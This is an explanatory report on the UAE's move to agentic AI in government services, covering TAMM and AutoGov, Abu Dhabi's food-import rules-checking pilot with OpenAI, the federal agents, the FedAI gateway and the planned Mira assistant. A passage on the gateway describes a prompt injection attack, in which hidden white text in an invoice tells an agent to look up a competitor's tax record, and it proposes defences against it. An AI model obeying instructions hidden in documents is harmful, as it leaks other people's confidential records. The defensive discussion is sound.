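The emirate of Ajman launched an agentic service for trade licences in August 2026. The business owner gets a notice before the licence expires and then goes to an AI assistant to renew it. If the owner also needs a valid lease, the system takes them through the lease renewal with the municipality and then returns to the licence, Fast Company Middle East reported. A programmer could have foreseen this detour, though, since a missing lease must be a common problem.

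AutoGov's simplest tasks look like scheduled automation, and AI may help where records are messy, but this is a guess.

 

Whether a service counts as agentic may not matter much to residents. Companies that spoke to the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, preferred to look at what a system does and how much autonomy it has, and argued against simply labelling it agentic or not. But the federal project's self-assessment uses such a label, so a federal copy of AutoGov could serve people well and still not count as agentic.

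### Why these services do not count towards the federal target

Even if Abu Dhabi automated every service it runs, the share of the federal government run on agentic AI would not change. However, 38 of the 1,199 services on TAMM are federal. Emirates ID renewal involves both governments. TAMM takes the request and checks the photo in partnership with the ICP, the federal identity authority, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2024), and the ICP issues the card.

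If AutoGov renews an Emirates ID, the ICP might want to count that as a converted service. That would be fair only if the ICP's own software checked and approved the renewal, not if Abu Dhabi's app merely filled in the usual federal form. The federal government is also planning its own assistant, Mira, for visas, identity documents, licences and fines, which would be a more direct way to meet the target.

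### The 13 billion dirham investment

Abu Dhabi is spending 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on its digital services by 2027, Rashid reported. It aims to become the first "AI-native" government, with AI built into the work of every public body. The money covers far more than TAMM. Lootah counts over 100 uses of AI running across more than 40 government entities, and another 200 in development. He considers the shared infrastructure more important than any single use, because each entity can draw on common data systems instead of building its own.

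The department says TAMM saves the government 722.8 million dirhams a year. At that rate, the savings would take 18 years to cover the full 13 billion dirham investment. The comparison is rough because the other projects should also bring savings, and some of TAMM's savings predate the investment. Still, it suggests that the case for the spending depends heavily on better services or on savings the emirate has yet to make.

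### Whether only a monarchy could do this

Axios attributes much of Abu Dhabi's progress to its political system, arguing that an all-powerful royal family that controls government and business can make sweeping changes that a democracy could not. Stanciuc, who drew on the Axios interviews, goes further, writing that TAMM works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state.

The argument is strongest on cooperation between offices. Before TAMM, residents had to navigate 80 websites and apps. To replace them, more than 40 entities had to accept common data standards, and any of them could have stalled to protect its own system. Al Hassan told Rashid that when she meets eight government groups, they have agreed on the goal before talks begin. "There is no more fighting," she said. Rashid attributes this to money, years of integration and the authority to require participation. An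 elected government can also compel its agencies to share data, but it may need a new law and has to answer objections in public. AutoGov began renewing licences in October 2025. The UK Government says British drivers gained the option of digital reminders for renewing their ten-year licences a month later.

Still, democracies can renew documents automatically, as Utah and Saskatchewan do with vehicle registration. The most striking part of AutoGov, renewal without a new request, therefore doesn't require a monarch. But these schemes refute only part of the argument, because each deals with one kind of document and needs far less cooperation than TAMM.

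Abu Dhabi was not especially fast either. TAMM launched in 2018, according to Apolitical, so AutoGov arrived after seven years of work. Apolitical's case study describes aligning the institutions as the hardest and most decisive task, which suggests that orders from the top were not enough. Public trust may also have helped, since people who distrust their government are unlikely to let it make payments for them. In a 2026 survey by the communications firm Edelman, 86 per cent of people in the UAE trusted their government to do the right thing, against 53 per cent across 28 other countries. Some respondents may have answered cautiously because the UAE limits criticism of its rulers.

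Abu Dhabi is betting that other governments can use its model. In October 2026 it launched TAMM Global to offer its services to governments worldwide, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026). The launch doesn't show that other governments will buy the services, and the real test will be whether an elected government can get its own agencies to share data through such a system.

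The federal government faces a similar test. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council can settle a dispute between the emirate's departments, but a federal agent may need records from seven separate governments, and a ruler's authority over one emirate's offices isn't enough by itself to obtain them.

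## Abu Dhabi's pilot for checking food import applications against written rules

An application to import food can fail for many reasons, and Abu Dhabi has begun using AI to look for them. On 2 November 2026, the emirate's government and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced Machine-Readable Government, a project to put rules into a form that AI can check applications against. The Department of Government Enablement, which also runs TAMM, leads the project. The first pilot, with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority, covers food imports.

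The pilot was "already in production" when the government announced it, according to a state news agency report published by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). In software, "in production" normally means that people are using a system for real work. A senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership with OpenAI began in early 2026, according to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026).

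Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) points out that the "AI-native" government is still a goal, with only one pilot so far, and that the announcement doesn't say how many services will follow. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) lists planned uses in construction permits, business and freelance licensing, data access, staff rules and procurement, and says the system will connect to TAMM.

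### How the software checks an application

According to the official description, the government translates a defined set of policies and regulations into machine-readable form. AI then helps officials assess whether an application complies, and each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it. Officials remain responsible for the final decision.

An invented case shows how this could work. Suppose a food regulation says that at least half of a product's shelf life must remain when it arrives. Someone has to turn that sentence into a test that a computer can apply:

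days from arrival to expiry ÷ days from production to expiry ≥ 0.5

An importer then applies to bring in a container of cheese, produced on 1 June 2026 and due to arrive on 1 November. The software reads the expiry date on the label as 6 March 2027. It compares the application with three clauses, also invented, and sends the results to an official.

| Clause | Requirement | What the software finds in the papers | Result |
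|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A health certificate from the exporting country | A certificate that matches the shipment | Pass |
| 9 | A list of ingredients in Arabic | A list on the photographed label | Pass |
| 12 | At least half of the shelf life left on arrival | 125 days left out of 278, or 45 per cent | Fail |

The official can open clause 12, compare the dates with the label and refuse the application, or first ask the importer for an explanation.

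The government hasn't explained how the pilot splits this work between an AI model and ordinary code. In one possible design, the model only finds the dates in the documents and a fixed program does the division, so the same dates would always give the same result. In another, the model reads both the clause and the application and judges whether they match. That would work for clauses that can't be checked with arithmetic, but the model could get the dates right and still reach the wrong conclusion. The official text refers to "real-time model computation", so a model probably does some work on each application, which would fit either design.

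### What a link to the clause secures

The link gives the official a reason to check. Suppose the label on the cheese reads 03/06/2027. The software read this in the American order, as 6 March, but the exporter meant 3 June. With the later date, 214 of 367 days remain, or 58 per cent, and the cheese passes. An official who sees clause 12 and the two dates could find the mistake in a minute, while one who sees only "non-compliant" wouldn't know where to look.

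The importer could find an error even faster, and has more reason to look for one. According to the launch announcement, each assessment will be traceable, but it doesn't specify whether applicants or only officials will be able to trace it. If importers received the clause and facts behind every refusal, they could correct many errors without a formal appeal.

Links should also help when a rule changes or turns out to be wrong. If the authority discovers a fault in its version of clause 12, it can pull up every application the clause affected, whereas with a paper archive someone would have to reread the files.

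### Errors that a link leaves in place

A link to the right clause doesn't prove that the clause was encoded correctly. Suppose the person who encoded clause 12 counted the remaining days from the date of application instead of arrival. The importer applied on 1 October, when 156 of the cheese's 278 days remained (assuming the March expiry date is correct). That is 56 per cent, so the cheese would pass. The result would still refer to clause 12, and an official who read the clause and glanced at the percentage might not notice the mistake.

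This encoding error would affect every shipment until someone found it, whereas a careless officer makes scattered mistakes and a colleague may handle the next case correctly. Importers would be slow to report the error because it works in their favour.

Links also help officials catch wrong refusals more than wrong approvals. A refusal can rest on one clause, so an official can check it by reading that clause. An approval is correct only if the application satisfies every clause that applies. If nobody encoded the clause on permitted preservatives, the official would see a list of passes with valid links and no sign that a clause was missing. To find the omission, the authority would need to compare the encoded rules with the full regulation, separately from reviewing applications.

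Some rules are hard to encode even when the person encoding them makes no mistake. A clause might require packaging to be "adequate", which depends on the food and the journey. A model can offer an opinion and cite the clause, but the citation adds little because the clause doesn't establish whether the packaging is adequate. Another clause might let the authority accept a shorter shelf life in special circumstances, for instance if a hotel will use all the cheese within a week. The software could flag this power, but the official has to decide whether to use it, and may forget to consider it after seeing a "fail".

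One department may also require a label that another department's rule forbids. CairoScene reports that putting regulations in a common format could help officials find overlaps and conflicts between departments, and test proposed changes before introducing them. This may be one of the project's more valuable uses, because it doesn't require software to judge applications. Someone with authority over both departments still has to decide which rule prevails.

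The pilot checks only documents. A container of cheese can have correct paperwork and still carry harmful bacteria, so faster document checks can't replace inspections and laboratory tests, though they could free up staff to do more of both.

### Earlier attempts to write law as code

The idea of turning legal rules into programs, often called "rules as code", is about forty years old. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, published by Marek Sergot and colleagues in 1986, translated a large part of a British statute into formal rules. A computer could then work out from facts about a person's birth and parents whether that person was a citizen, and show the chain of rules it had used. Traceable reasons are therefore not new, and neither is the problem of vague terms. The Act requires applicants for naturalisation to be of "good character", and a program can ask an official whether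 an applicant meets that condition but can't derive the answer from the statute.

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko later designed a programming language to reduce the risk of mistranslating law into code, described in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). Each piece of code sits next to the legal text it implements, so that a lawyer can check the two together. When they used the language to encode French family benefits, they found an error in the government's software. This suggests that an official system can run for a long time with a rule wrongly encoded, and that close comparison with the text can expose the error. Abu Dhabi could use the same method, with a lawyer at the food authority signing off each encoded clause.

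New Zealand tried writing code for rules while they were still being drafted. Its *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) recommended that policy staff, lawyers and programmers develop a rule and its code together, because trying to write the code exposes ambiguities while the wording can still be changed. Abu Dhabi's pilot begins with existing regulations, so it will inherit any ambiguities in them. Testing proposed changes to the regulations in machine-readable form would bring the emirate closer to New Zealand's approach.

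The official announcement calls the initiative the world's first "AI-native" project of its kind. That claim depends largely on the word "AI-native", since similar work came before it. AI mainly adds the ability to read untidy documents, and perhaps to help translate the rules. Earlier systems needed someone to type in the facts in a fixed form, which was a large part of the labour. A language model can take them from a scanned certificate, though it occasionally misreads them, as it did with the cheese label.

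### Who makes the decision

As officially described, the pilot is at the second degree of delegation, where the software recommends and an official decides. Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*, likewise describes the models as helping officials, who make the final decisions.

CairoScene's account is less consistent. It also says that officials remain responsible for final decisions, but it adds that human judgement stays in place "for complex cases" and that routine approvals could go through around the clock. If an official has to approve every application, overnight approvals would require officials to work at night. The simplest way to get approvals at all hours is to let the software approve straightforward cases alone, which would be the fourth degree. CairoScene may only mean, however, that the checking continues overnight and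 an official signs in the morning.

The project's limits also leave open the possibility that the software decides some cases alone. According to CairoScene, the framework is not meant to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. This exclusion would serve little purpose if a human made every decision, though it may just be a precaution for later versions.

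Much will depend on how the department interprets the exclusion. A refused freelance licence can stop someone from earning a living, so it would be hard to argue that such a case doesn't materially affect eligibility, yet freelance licensing is on the list of planned uses. The exclusion and the planned use are compatible if the software only makes recommendations in such cases. Food imports are a sensible place to start by comparison, since most applicants are presumably companies and many requirements concern dates and documents. Even so, a wrong refusal could leave perishable cargo to spoil, and people could become ill if unsafe food is approved.

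It would make sense for the authority to let software approve low-risk foods that pass every clause and send every failure to an official. The authority could then check a random sample of the automatic approvals. Importers of routine goods would get faster decisions, and a person would read every refusal before it was issued. Neither the announcement nor the press accounts describe such an arrangement.

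### Claimed time savings and missing error rates

The main claim for the project is that it will cut processing from days to minutes. The phrase is in the headline of Essaid's article, and CairoScene says approvals that took days of manual review "could" take minutes. Both are forecasts, and the launch accounts give no measured times from the food import pilot, although a system already in production should be generating them.

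The forecast is plausible for the checking itself, since a model can read a certificate in seconds. The importer's total wait would also include time in the official's queue and any delay caused by a missing document.

The launch accounts don't give an error rate either, and a single accuracy figure would not be enough. If 50 of 1,000 applications break the rules, and the software passes 10 of those but judges all the others correctly, it is 99 per cent accurate but misses a fifth of the applications it was supposed to catch. The authority would need to report wrong passes and wrong failures separately. To measure wrong passes, it would have to recheck a sample of the applications the software had cleared, ideally with officials who hadn't seen the software's result.

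The share of recommendations that officials reverse would also be worth publishing, but it is hard to interpret by itself. A low figure could mean that the software is nearly always right, or that busy officials approve whatever it recommends.

### Where the computing runs

The AI processing runs on graphics chips (GPUs) in data centres inside the UAE, through a service OpenAI calls inference residency. Inference is the work a trained model does when it answers a request. CairoScene adds that the Abu Dhabi government owns the data generated through the system and that this data is not used to train AI models.

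Local inference doesn't necessarily keep every step in the country. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* states that the guarantee covers work on GPUs, but other processing may happen elsewhere, including routing requests and extracting text from PDF and Word files. A food import application may consist largely of such files. These terms apply to the versions of ChatGPT for large organisations and universities. OpenAI has separate terms for customers who build its models into their own software, and the launch accounts don't specify which arrangement the pilot uses.

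For cheese certificates, the difference is probably minor. It would matter more if the project were extended to staff rules, because those files could contain medical or disciplinary records. The same terms exclude some of OpenAI's more agentic products, including its workspace agents, from UAE inference residency. A government that wanted to use those agents with local processing would have to wait or use another product. Even with local data centres, the emirate would still depend on OpenAI for the models.

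### The other OpenAI agreements

Machine-Readable Government was part of a set of four agreements with OpenAI. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Abu Dhabi's Crown Prince, watched the signing after meeting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Two of the others are commercial. ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's Frontier platform to connect and coordinate AI agents in its industrial operations, according to TradeArabia's *ADNOC partners with OpenAI, G42 to advance AI across energy operations* (2026). Mubadala, the emirate's sovereign investor, will use AI to analyse investments, look for opportunities and assess risks.

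The fourth agreement is a five-year commitment by OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, to promote AI in government, business and education across the UAE. Inception42 also worked on the food import pilot, so a federal ministry that wanted a similar system could turn to a supplier with some experience of building one. The ministry would still have to encode its own regulations.

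## The first four federal agents and the FedAI platform

The federal government launched its first four AI agents on 20 May 2026, at the Abu Dhabi retreat where Al Gergawi presented the project's five tracks. They cover procurement, tax auditing, technical support and "customer happiness", the government's name for customer service. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes most of them as supporting employees who already do the work. This is a more modest role than the autonomous execution and decision-making that Sheikh Mohammed had promised less than a month earlier.

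| Agent | Whom it helps | Official claim | Probable degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Teams that buy goods and services | Simplifies the search for suppliers and speeds up purchases | Second |
| Tax auditing | Presumably tax auditors | Improves the checking of data and the review of taxes | First or second |
| Customer happiness | Employees who answer the public | Finds information for them quickly | First |
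| Technical support | IT staff | Manages IT services and helps to solve faults | Third or fourth for routine tasks |

The degrees are estimates because the descriptions cover what each agent should improve but not who approves its work. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) also describes tools for staff.

### Procurement, customer service and technical support

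The customer happiness agent has the narrowest job, which is to give human "service agents" quick access to information. When a resident calls about a delayed application, for instance, the software might find the file and the relevant rule while the employee talks. The employee still gives the answer, but has only a few seconds to notice if the software has found the wrong rule.

The procurement agent is harder to place because "streamlining" a purchase could mean several things. If the software only drafts documents and reminds people of deadlines, the buying team keeps every decision. If it also ranks the bids, it could have more influence than its description suggests. Suppose forty companies bid for a contract and the team reads only the five bids the agent ranks highest. The team still chooses the winner, so the award is at the second degree, but the software has in effect rejected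 the other thirty-five companies by itself.

The other agents support staff, but the technical support agent seems to do some of the work alone, since it "manages IT services" as well as assisting technical teams. Resetting a password or restarting a stalled program would be sensible tasks to give it, because an engineer can quickly check whether they worked and can usually undo them. The risk is that an agent with enough access to restart a government server can also take it offline.

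Other parts of the Emirati state had already gone further. At the same retreat, Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister and head of ADNOC, said the oil company had more than 115 agents in areas such as human resources, finance, procurement and auditing. Its employees had also built 3,000 agentic models for their daily tasks. The federal government could learn from this, but mostly about internal work, because a company can privately correct a false alarm in an audit of its own accounts, while one in a tax audit affects someone outside the government.

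### The tax auditing agent

Dubai Media Office doesn't name the body that uses the tax auditing agent, but it is presumably the Federal Tax Authority. In April 2026 the authority had 743,000 companies and people registered for corporate tax and 587,000 for value added tax, according to maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026). Auditors can't check that many accounts by hand, so they have to choose which ones to audit. Alvarez & Marsal's *From VAT to Corporate Tax* (2025), a consultancy alert, describes the authority's audits as risk-based, meaning it concentrates on the taxpayers most likely to have made mistakes or cheated.

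In a tax audit, someone picks the company, compares its returns with other records, judges whether a discrepancy is an error, and decides what the company owes and whether to penalise it. The official claim that the agent improves data verification and tax review best fits the step of comparing records. An agent at the first degree would give the auditor a list of invoices that don't match the return. An agent at the second degree would also propose a finding, such as 40,000 dirhams of undeclared sales. The description neither lists penalties among the agent's tasks nor rules them out.

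Three weeks before the launch, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, the finance minister and the authority's chairman, described a bigger role for AI. He told the board that the government was moving to an "era of autonomous systems" that could make highly accurate decisions at unprecedented speed, freeing employees to focus on planning, oversight and innovation. If employees oversee decisions instead of making them, the software is at the fourth degree. He was probably describing his goal for the authority, while the launch text describes what it has now. But a change in internal procedure could give the agent this bigger role without taxpayers ever hearing about it.

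An example with invented error rates shows why that change would matter. Suppose 5 per cent of the 587,000 businesses registered for value added tax, or 29,350, have made a serious error, and an agent flags 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 26,400 businesses correctly and 27,900 incorrectly, so more than half of the flagged businesses would have made no serious error. That is tolerable if a flag only prompts an auditor to look at the file, but it would be disastrous if the flag led straight to a penalty.

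Since January 2026 the authority has also been able to audit up to fifteen years back, instead of the usual five, in cases such as tax evasion or failure to register, according to DLA Piper's *UAE tax procedures law changes as per 1 January 2026*. The UAE introduced value added tax only in 2018, so for that tax the full fifteen years won't be available until 2033. An auditor short of time might check a sample of old invoices, but an agent could read all of them at little extra cost. It would find more evasion, but also more innocent irregularities. Companies ordinarily have to keep records for five years, with two more in some refund cases, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UAE updates tax procedures* (2026). If the software flags an honest company's eight-year-old invoices as possible evasion, the company may already have thrown away the records that would clear it.

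Most of the results the authority has publicised concern refunds. HiDubai Focus reports in *UAE Federal Tax Authority harnesses AI to overhaul tax services* that when a citizen's new home gets its completion certificate, an app now creates the claim for the tax paid on construction, and the owner finishes it online. The scheme had refunded about 3.72 billion dirhams by the end of March 2026, but this total measures how much people built, and a program that follows fixed rules could create the claims. According to The National's *UAE's new AI platform to slash VAT refund time for tourists* (2026), the authority introduced an AI platform in October to pay tourists' refunds within a day instead of up to nine.

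Faster refunds are welcome but are weak evidence of how well an agent will handle audits. A tourist wants the money and has usually supplied the receipts, while a company under audit may dispute every figure. The most useful measure of the audit agent would be the share of its findings upheld after an officer's review and any appeal by the taxpayer.

The authority already has some experience with AI. In October 2025 it introduced FTAGPT, a chat tool that answers employees' questions about tax law, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's FTA launches AI tools to simplify tax filing, support taxpayers* (2025). By June 2026 it was using AI to analyse data, assess risk and process requests, its director general, Abdulaziz Al Mulla, said in Gulf News' *Smart kiosks, digital invoices cut processing times in UAE's evolving tax ecosystem*. It introduces each use in phases, from a trial to full operation,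 and it isn't clear which phase the audit agent has reached. In late November the authority was still looking for new ideas at what Aletihad described as a hackathon on agentic AI and tax.

There is even less public information about the other three agents. The accounts of the September council meeting and the November Cabinet meeting cover the wider project and include no results for any of the four agents.

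### What FedAI provides

The four agents went live before the government had a shared platform for them. In September, the ministerial council chaired by Sheikh Mansour reviewed plans for one, named FedAI, and moved the Agentic AI Project into its implementation phase, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI*. Ministries had surveyed their work and proposed projects in the previous phase, and would now launch those projects. The Cabinet approved FedAI on 25 November.

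FedAI is a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents. Without it, each of the fifty ministries and authorities would have to choose a model, negotiate a contract, connect the model to its databases and check that the result is secure on its own, and the smaller ones might do it badly. The platform also lets them share finished solutions, which should lower costs and speed up projects, according to Gulf News.

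Sharing will suit some agents better than others. Every ministry buys office equipment under the same federal financial policies, so a second ministry could adopt the procurement agent with few changes, but a tax audit agent would be of little use elsewhere because no other ministry audits tax returns. If the procurement agent misreads a rule about small suppliers, every ministry that uses it will make the same mistake. One correction fixes the problem everywhere when all of them use a single running copy, but if each has adapted its own copy, somebody has to find and repair every version.

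The National AI Gateway is the platform's entry point. The Cabinet calls it a "single secure point of access", which resembles what engineers usually mean by an AI gateway, software that every request to a model has to pass through. Al Bayan describes something closer to a catalogue, where a ministry can look up approved suppliers, available products, examples of use and the technical requirements for connecting them. The gateway could well be both, but only the software the Cabinet seems to describe could control an agent after a ministry has installed it, by stopping requests while the agent is working.

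### How a request could travel through the platform

Suppose a company in Sharjah wants to open a car rental business, which needs approval from the federal Ministry of Interior. Suppose also that the ministry has an agent for such applications, and that the agent must check that the company is registered for tax. The agent and the tax requirement are invented for this example. Under the April policy on data sharing, the ministry should be able to get this information from the tax authority instead of asking the company. The route below assumes that the gateway is a checkpoint.

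| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent receives the application and sends a request to the gateway, with proof of its identity. | Inferred from the Cabinet's description of a single point of access |
| 2. The gateway checks whether this agent may use the model, and records the request. | Inferred from how such gateways usually work |
| 3. The gateway passes the request to a model on government servers. | Al Bayan reports that FedAI can host open models. The routing is inferred |
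| 4. The model reads the application and replies that the agent needs the company's tax status. | Inferred from how agents usually work |
| 5. The agent asks the tax authority's database, which checks the agent's permission and confirms the registration. | The April policy provides for sharing. The route and the check are inferred |
| 6. The model drafts a recommendation and the agent sends it to an officer. | Inferred, at the second degree of delegation |

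If requests for data in the fifth step also pass through the gateway, the government will have one record of everything an agent has looked up, which would help an investigator after a mistake. If agents contact databases directly, the gateway will record only their exchanges with the model, and an investigator would have to piece the rest together from several ministries' logs.

The third step affects privacy because the model needs details from the application, perhaps including the owner's identity number, to write its recommendation. Those details stay with the government if the model runs on a government server, but they also go to a company's cloud if the gateway sends the request to a model there.

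The four agents from May must have started on other systems, since the Cabinet approved FedAI six months later. The strategy's target for secure government infrastructure gives ministries a reason to move the agents to FedAI, but the Cabinet's account includes no timetable.

### The 17 partners

On 27 November Sheikh Hamdan, Dubai's Crown Prince, attended the announcement of FedAI's first 17 partners. He said the aim was to move from testing AI applications to using them in everyday government work, Al Bayan reported.

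Five of the partners are large American technology companies: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM. Another partner, Cohere, is a Canadian company that develops language models. The Emirati partners include the telecoms companies e& and du, the data centre operator Moro Hub, and G42 and three companies from its group (Inception42, Core42 and Presight). OpenAI, which supplies the models for Abu Dhabi's food import pilot, isn't on the list, but its models might still reach ministries through a partner that resells them. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) describes a separate set of partnerships, in which the government named nine companies to train its employees.

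Arabic.AI, a smaller Emirati partner, develops its own language models with a focus on Arabic. That focus could be important because the government's laws and files are largely in Arabic. The company's founder, Nour Al Hassan, described its product as AI that "runs on infrastructure our institutions control", according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026).

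Neither Al Bayan nor Gokulan, who covered the announcement for Gulf News, reports how the government chose the partners, what it will pay them or what each will supply. The listed companies are approved sources, but the list doesn't show that any ministry has bought anything from them.

### What "sovereign" can mean with foreign suppliers

Officials call FedAI a "sovereign" platform, a word that can refer to very different amounts of control.

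At a minimum, it means that the computers and the data are in the UAE. This protects against some risks, such as a damaged undersea cable, but a foreign company may still operate the computers. Location doesn't determine which country's law applies either. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad.

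Al Hassan's phrase suggests a stricter meaning, in which the government or a local company also operates the computers and holds the keys that decrypt the data. A foreign supplier might then provide the software without being able to read the files, but it could still withdraw the model or stop updating it.

The government has the most control over a model when it holds a copy on its own servers, because the developer can't switch that copy off. Developers of open models publish the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. FedAI will host open models on sovereign infrastructure, according to Al Bayan.

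Even then, the servers need advanced chips. American companies design most of these, and the US government limits their export. It relaxed the limits for the UAE after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. The decision showed that the UAE's access to the chips depends on its relations with Washington.

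People who worry about this dependence can argue that a ministry that hands a service to agents will move its employees to other work, and that after a few years few of them will remember how to run the service by hand. If the supplier then doubles its price, or its home government orders it to stop, the ministry can't easily refuse or go back to manual work. A model in a supplier's cloud can stop the same day a dispute begins, whereas the installed foreign software governments have used for decades usually keeps working. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also lists an IBM study that identifies dependence on AI vendors as the next risk for companies in the UAE. The risk is real, though IBM may hope to sell these companies a remedy.

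The government aims to avoid relying on any single supplier. FedAI is supposed to be open to new models as they appear and to let ministries choose among many. The AI minister, Al Olama, said at the announcement that technologies change and that governments stay ahead by investing in readiness and continuous learning.

This is good protection if one company fails or raises its prices. It works less well in a political dispute, because five of the partners are under the same American jurisdiction and the local ones probably need American chips. Switching is also harder than a list of 17 names suggests. A new model may interpret the same instructions differently, so the ministry would have to repeat its tests before using it on real applications. A ministry could prepare by keeping an open model in reserve and running old cases through it a few times a year. The reserve model might be slower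 or less accurate, but the service would continue.

### What the gateway protects and what it concentrates

A checkpoint that every request has to pass would let the government block a faulty agent in one place instead of asking each ministry to find it. It would also show which agents use which models. Al Bayan presents FedAI as a governed replacement for the unregulated use of online tools. An employee who pastes a tax file into a public chatbot may be sending it to a company that has no contract with the government. Employees are less likely to do this if they have an approved tool that works well.

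But the gateway would also concentrate the risks. If it failed, agents in every ministry could stop at once. An attacker who stole an administrator's password might be able to give a malicious agent access to many systems. The gateway's records would also be worth stealing, because they could contain details from tax, health and immigration cases that ministries previously kept apart. A second gateway on separate equipment would help with failures, but it would give attackers another target.

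Some attacks would get past the gateway. A dishonest company could hide an instruction in an invoice, in white letters on a white page, to look up a competitor's tax record. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, the request comes from a known agent and goes to a database it often uses, so the gateway may not block it. A better defence is to give the agent access only to the file it is working on, so that the request fails whatever the invoice contains.

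That fits a security approach called zero trust, and the Cabinet approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy at the same meeting as FedAI. Older networks often trusted anyone who had got past the outer defences. In a zero trust system, each database checks, for every request, who is asking and whether they need that particular record. The car rental agent would have to prove its identity to the gateway and again to the tax authority, and its permission could expire when the case closes.

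The Cabinet's account names the policy but doesn't describe its contents, so it is unclear whether the policy has specific rules for agents. Agents need such rules because many security checks assume a human user. For example, a system can ask an employee to confirm a login on a phone, but an agent that makes hundreds of requests overnight can't do this. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) also mentions an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers would audit continuously.

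### Rules for buying AI

The Cabinet also added a section on AI procurement to the federal government's financial policies, presumably because ordinary purchasing rules would fit AI badly. The published account doesn't include the text of this section or of the security policy.

The supplier of an AI model can change it after a ministry has signed the contract, so an agent that passed its tests in January may handle some applications differently after an update in March. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes and let the ministry keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

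The price is also hard to predict. Suppliers often charge for the amount of text a model processes, and an agent may need ten steps for one case and forty for the next. A ministry that budgets for the simple case could spend four times as much on the difficult one. It could cap spending, but then it has to decide what happens to applications left half finished when the money runs out.

FedAI's list of approved suppliers should speed up buying, since ministries won't have to vet each company from scratch. The list also gives the first 17 companies an advantage over later entrants, although the term "first cohort" implies that the government will add more. The rules could reduce this advantage by requiring every supplier to hand over each agent's instructions, test cases and records in a form that competitors can use.

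The procurement agent could create a conflict of interest. It may run on a model from a company that wants to sell more AI to the government. If the agent helps rank bids for AI contracts, that company's model would be used to compare its own bid with those of its rivals. The rankings might be fair, but a losing bidder would have good reason to doubt them. Ministries could avoid the problem by having only people evaluate bids for AI contracts.

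## Mira, the planned assistant for visas, identity documents, licences and fines

Most residents will never deal with FedAI directly, but the government wants them to notice Mira, the project's AI assistant. Mira is meant to take a request in conversation, find the right service and complete the procedure. Sheikh Mohammed unveiled it on 23 November 2026 at Expo City Dubai, in front of about 1,000 senior federal officials, but it is not yet available to use.

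The first services are due in March 2027 and cover residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026). The others will follow in phases, and the government aims to have all its services on Mira by the end of 2027. Two days after the launch, the Cabinet reviewed the rollout plan. Sheikh Mohammed instructed all federal entities to connect their services to Mira on timelines approved by the Cabinet, Gulf News reported.

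By 30 November officials were back at Expo City for a workshop on preparing their services, according to Emirates 24|7's *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’* (2026). Al Bayan reported that Al Gergawi told them the government was moving from improving services to redesigning the whole experience of using them. The first launch was then three to four months away.

Mira is scheduled to include every federal service by December 2027, four months before the deadline for the 50 per cent target. Either being on Mira isn't enough for a service to count as converted, or the target will be much easier to meet than it sounded in April.

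### What Mira adds to the existing chatbot

The government's national portal already has a chatbot, U-Ask. It explains what a service requires and links to the application, in Arabic and English, according to Khaleej Times. Sheikh Mohammed said Mira would also carry out the transaction and coordinate with the offices involved.

He gave five examples of users, which Al Bayan published in full: a parent asking how a child is doing at a government school, a patient who keeps track of appointments and talks to a doctor by phone, an investor renewing contracts, a pensioner asking about a pension, and a citizen renewing a passport or identity card. The parent and the pensioner only want information. To answer them, Mira would need access to their records, which U-Ask doesn't need for its general guidance. Mira would make no decision about them.

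The promise about language is unclear, and the launch accounts don't list the languages Mira will support. In the English text of the Cabinet statement, people will speak to the government "in their own language". According to Al Bayan, Sheikh Mohammed used an Arabic phrase at the launch closer to "in their simple language", which could just mean everyday Arabic instead of official terms. Saseendran reports the broader promise, that Mira will overcome language barriers and let people use the language they prefer.

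For a resident who speaks Malayalam or Bengali, this could be the most useful part of the project. But if Mira turns a spoken request into an Arabic application, the resident may be unable to read what it submits, and so miss mistakes. Mira could translate the application back, but if it misinterpreted the request, the same error could affect the translation. Dates, names and passport numbers are easier to check in any language, so Mira should at least show those separately.

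### A residency renewal now and with Mira

Suppose an accountant in Sharjah sponsors a spouse's residence visa. Foreigners in the UAE usually need a sponsor, such as an employer or a relative, and the sponsor handles the application. To renew the visa today, the accountant logs in to the ICP's website or app, picks the right service, fills in a form and uploads documents. The required documents vary but might include proof of income, a lease and proof of health insurance. The spouse also takes a medical test.

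| Step | Now | With Mira | What officials have explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The accountant finds the right form | The accountant says what the family needs | Explained |
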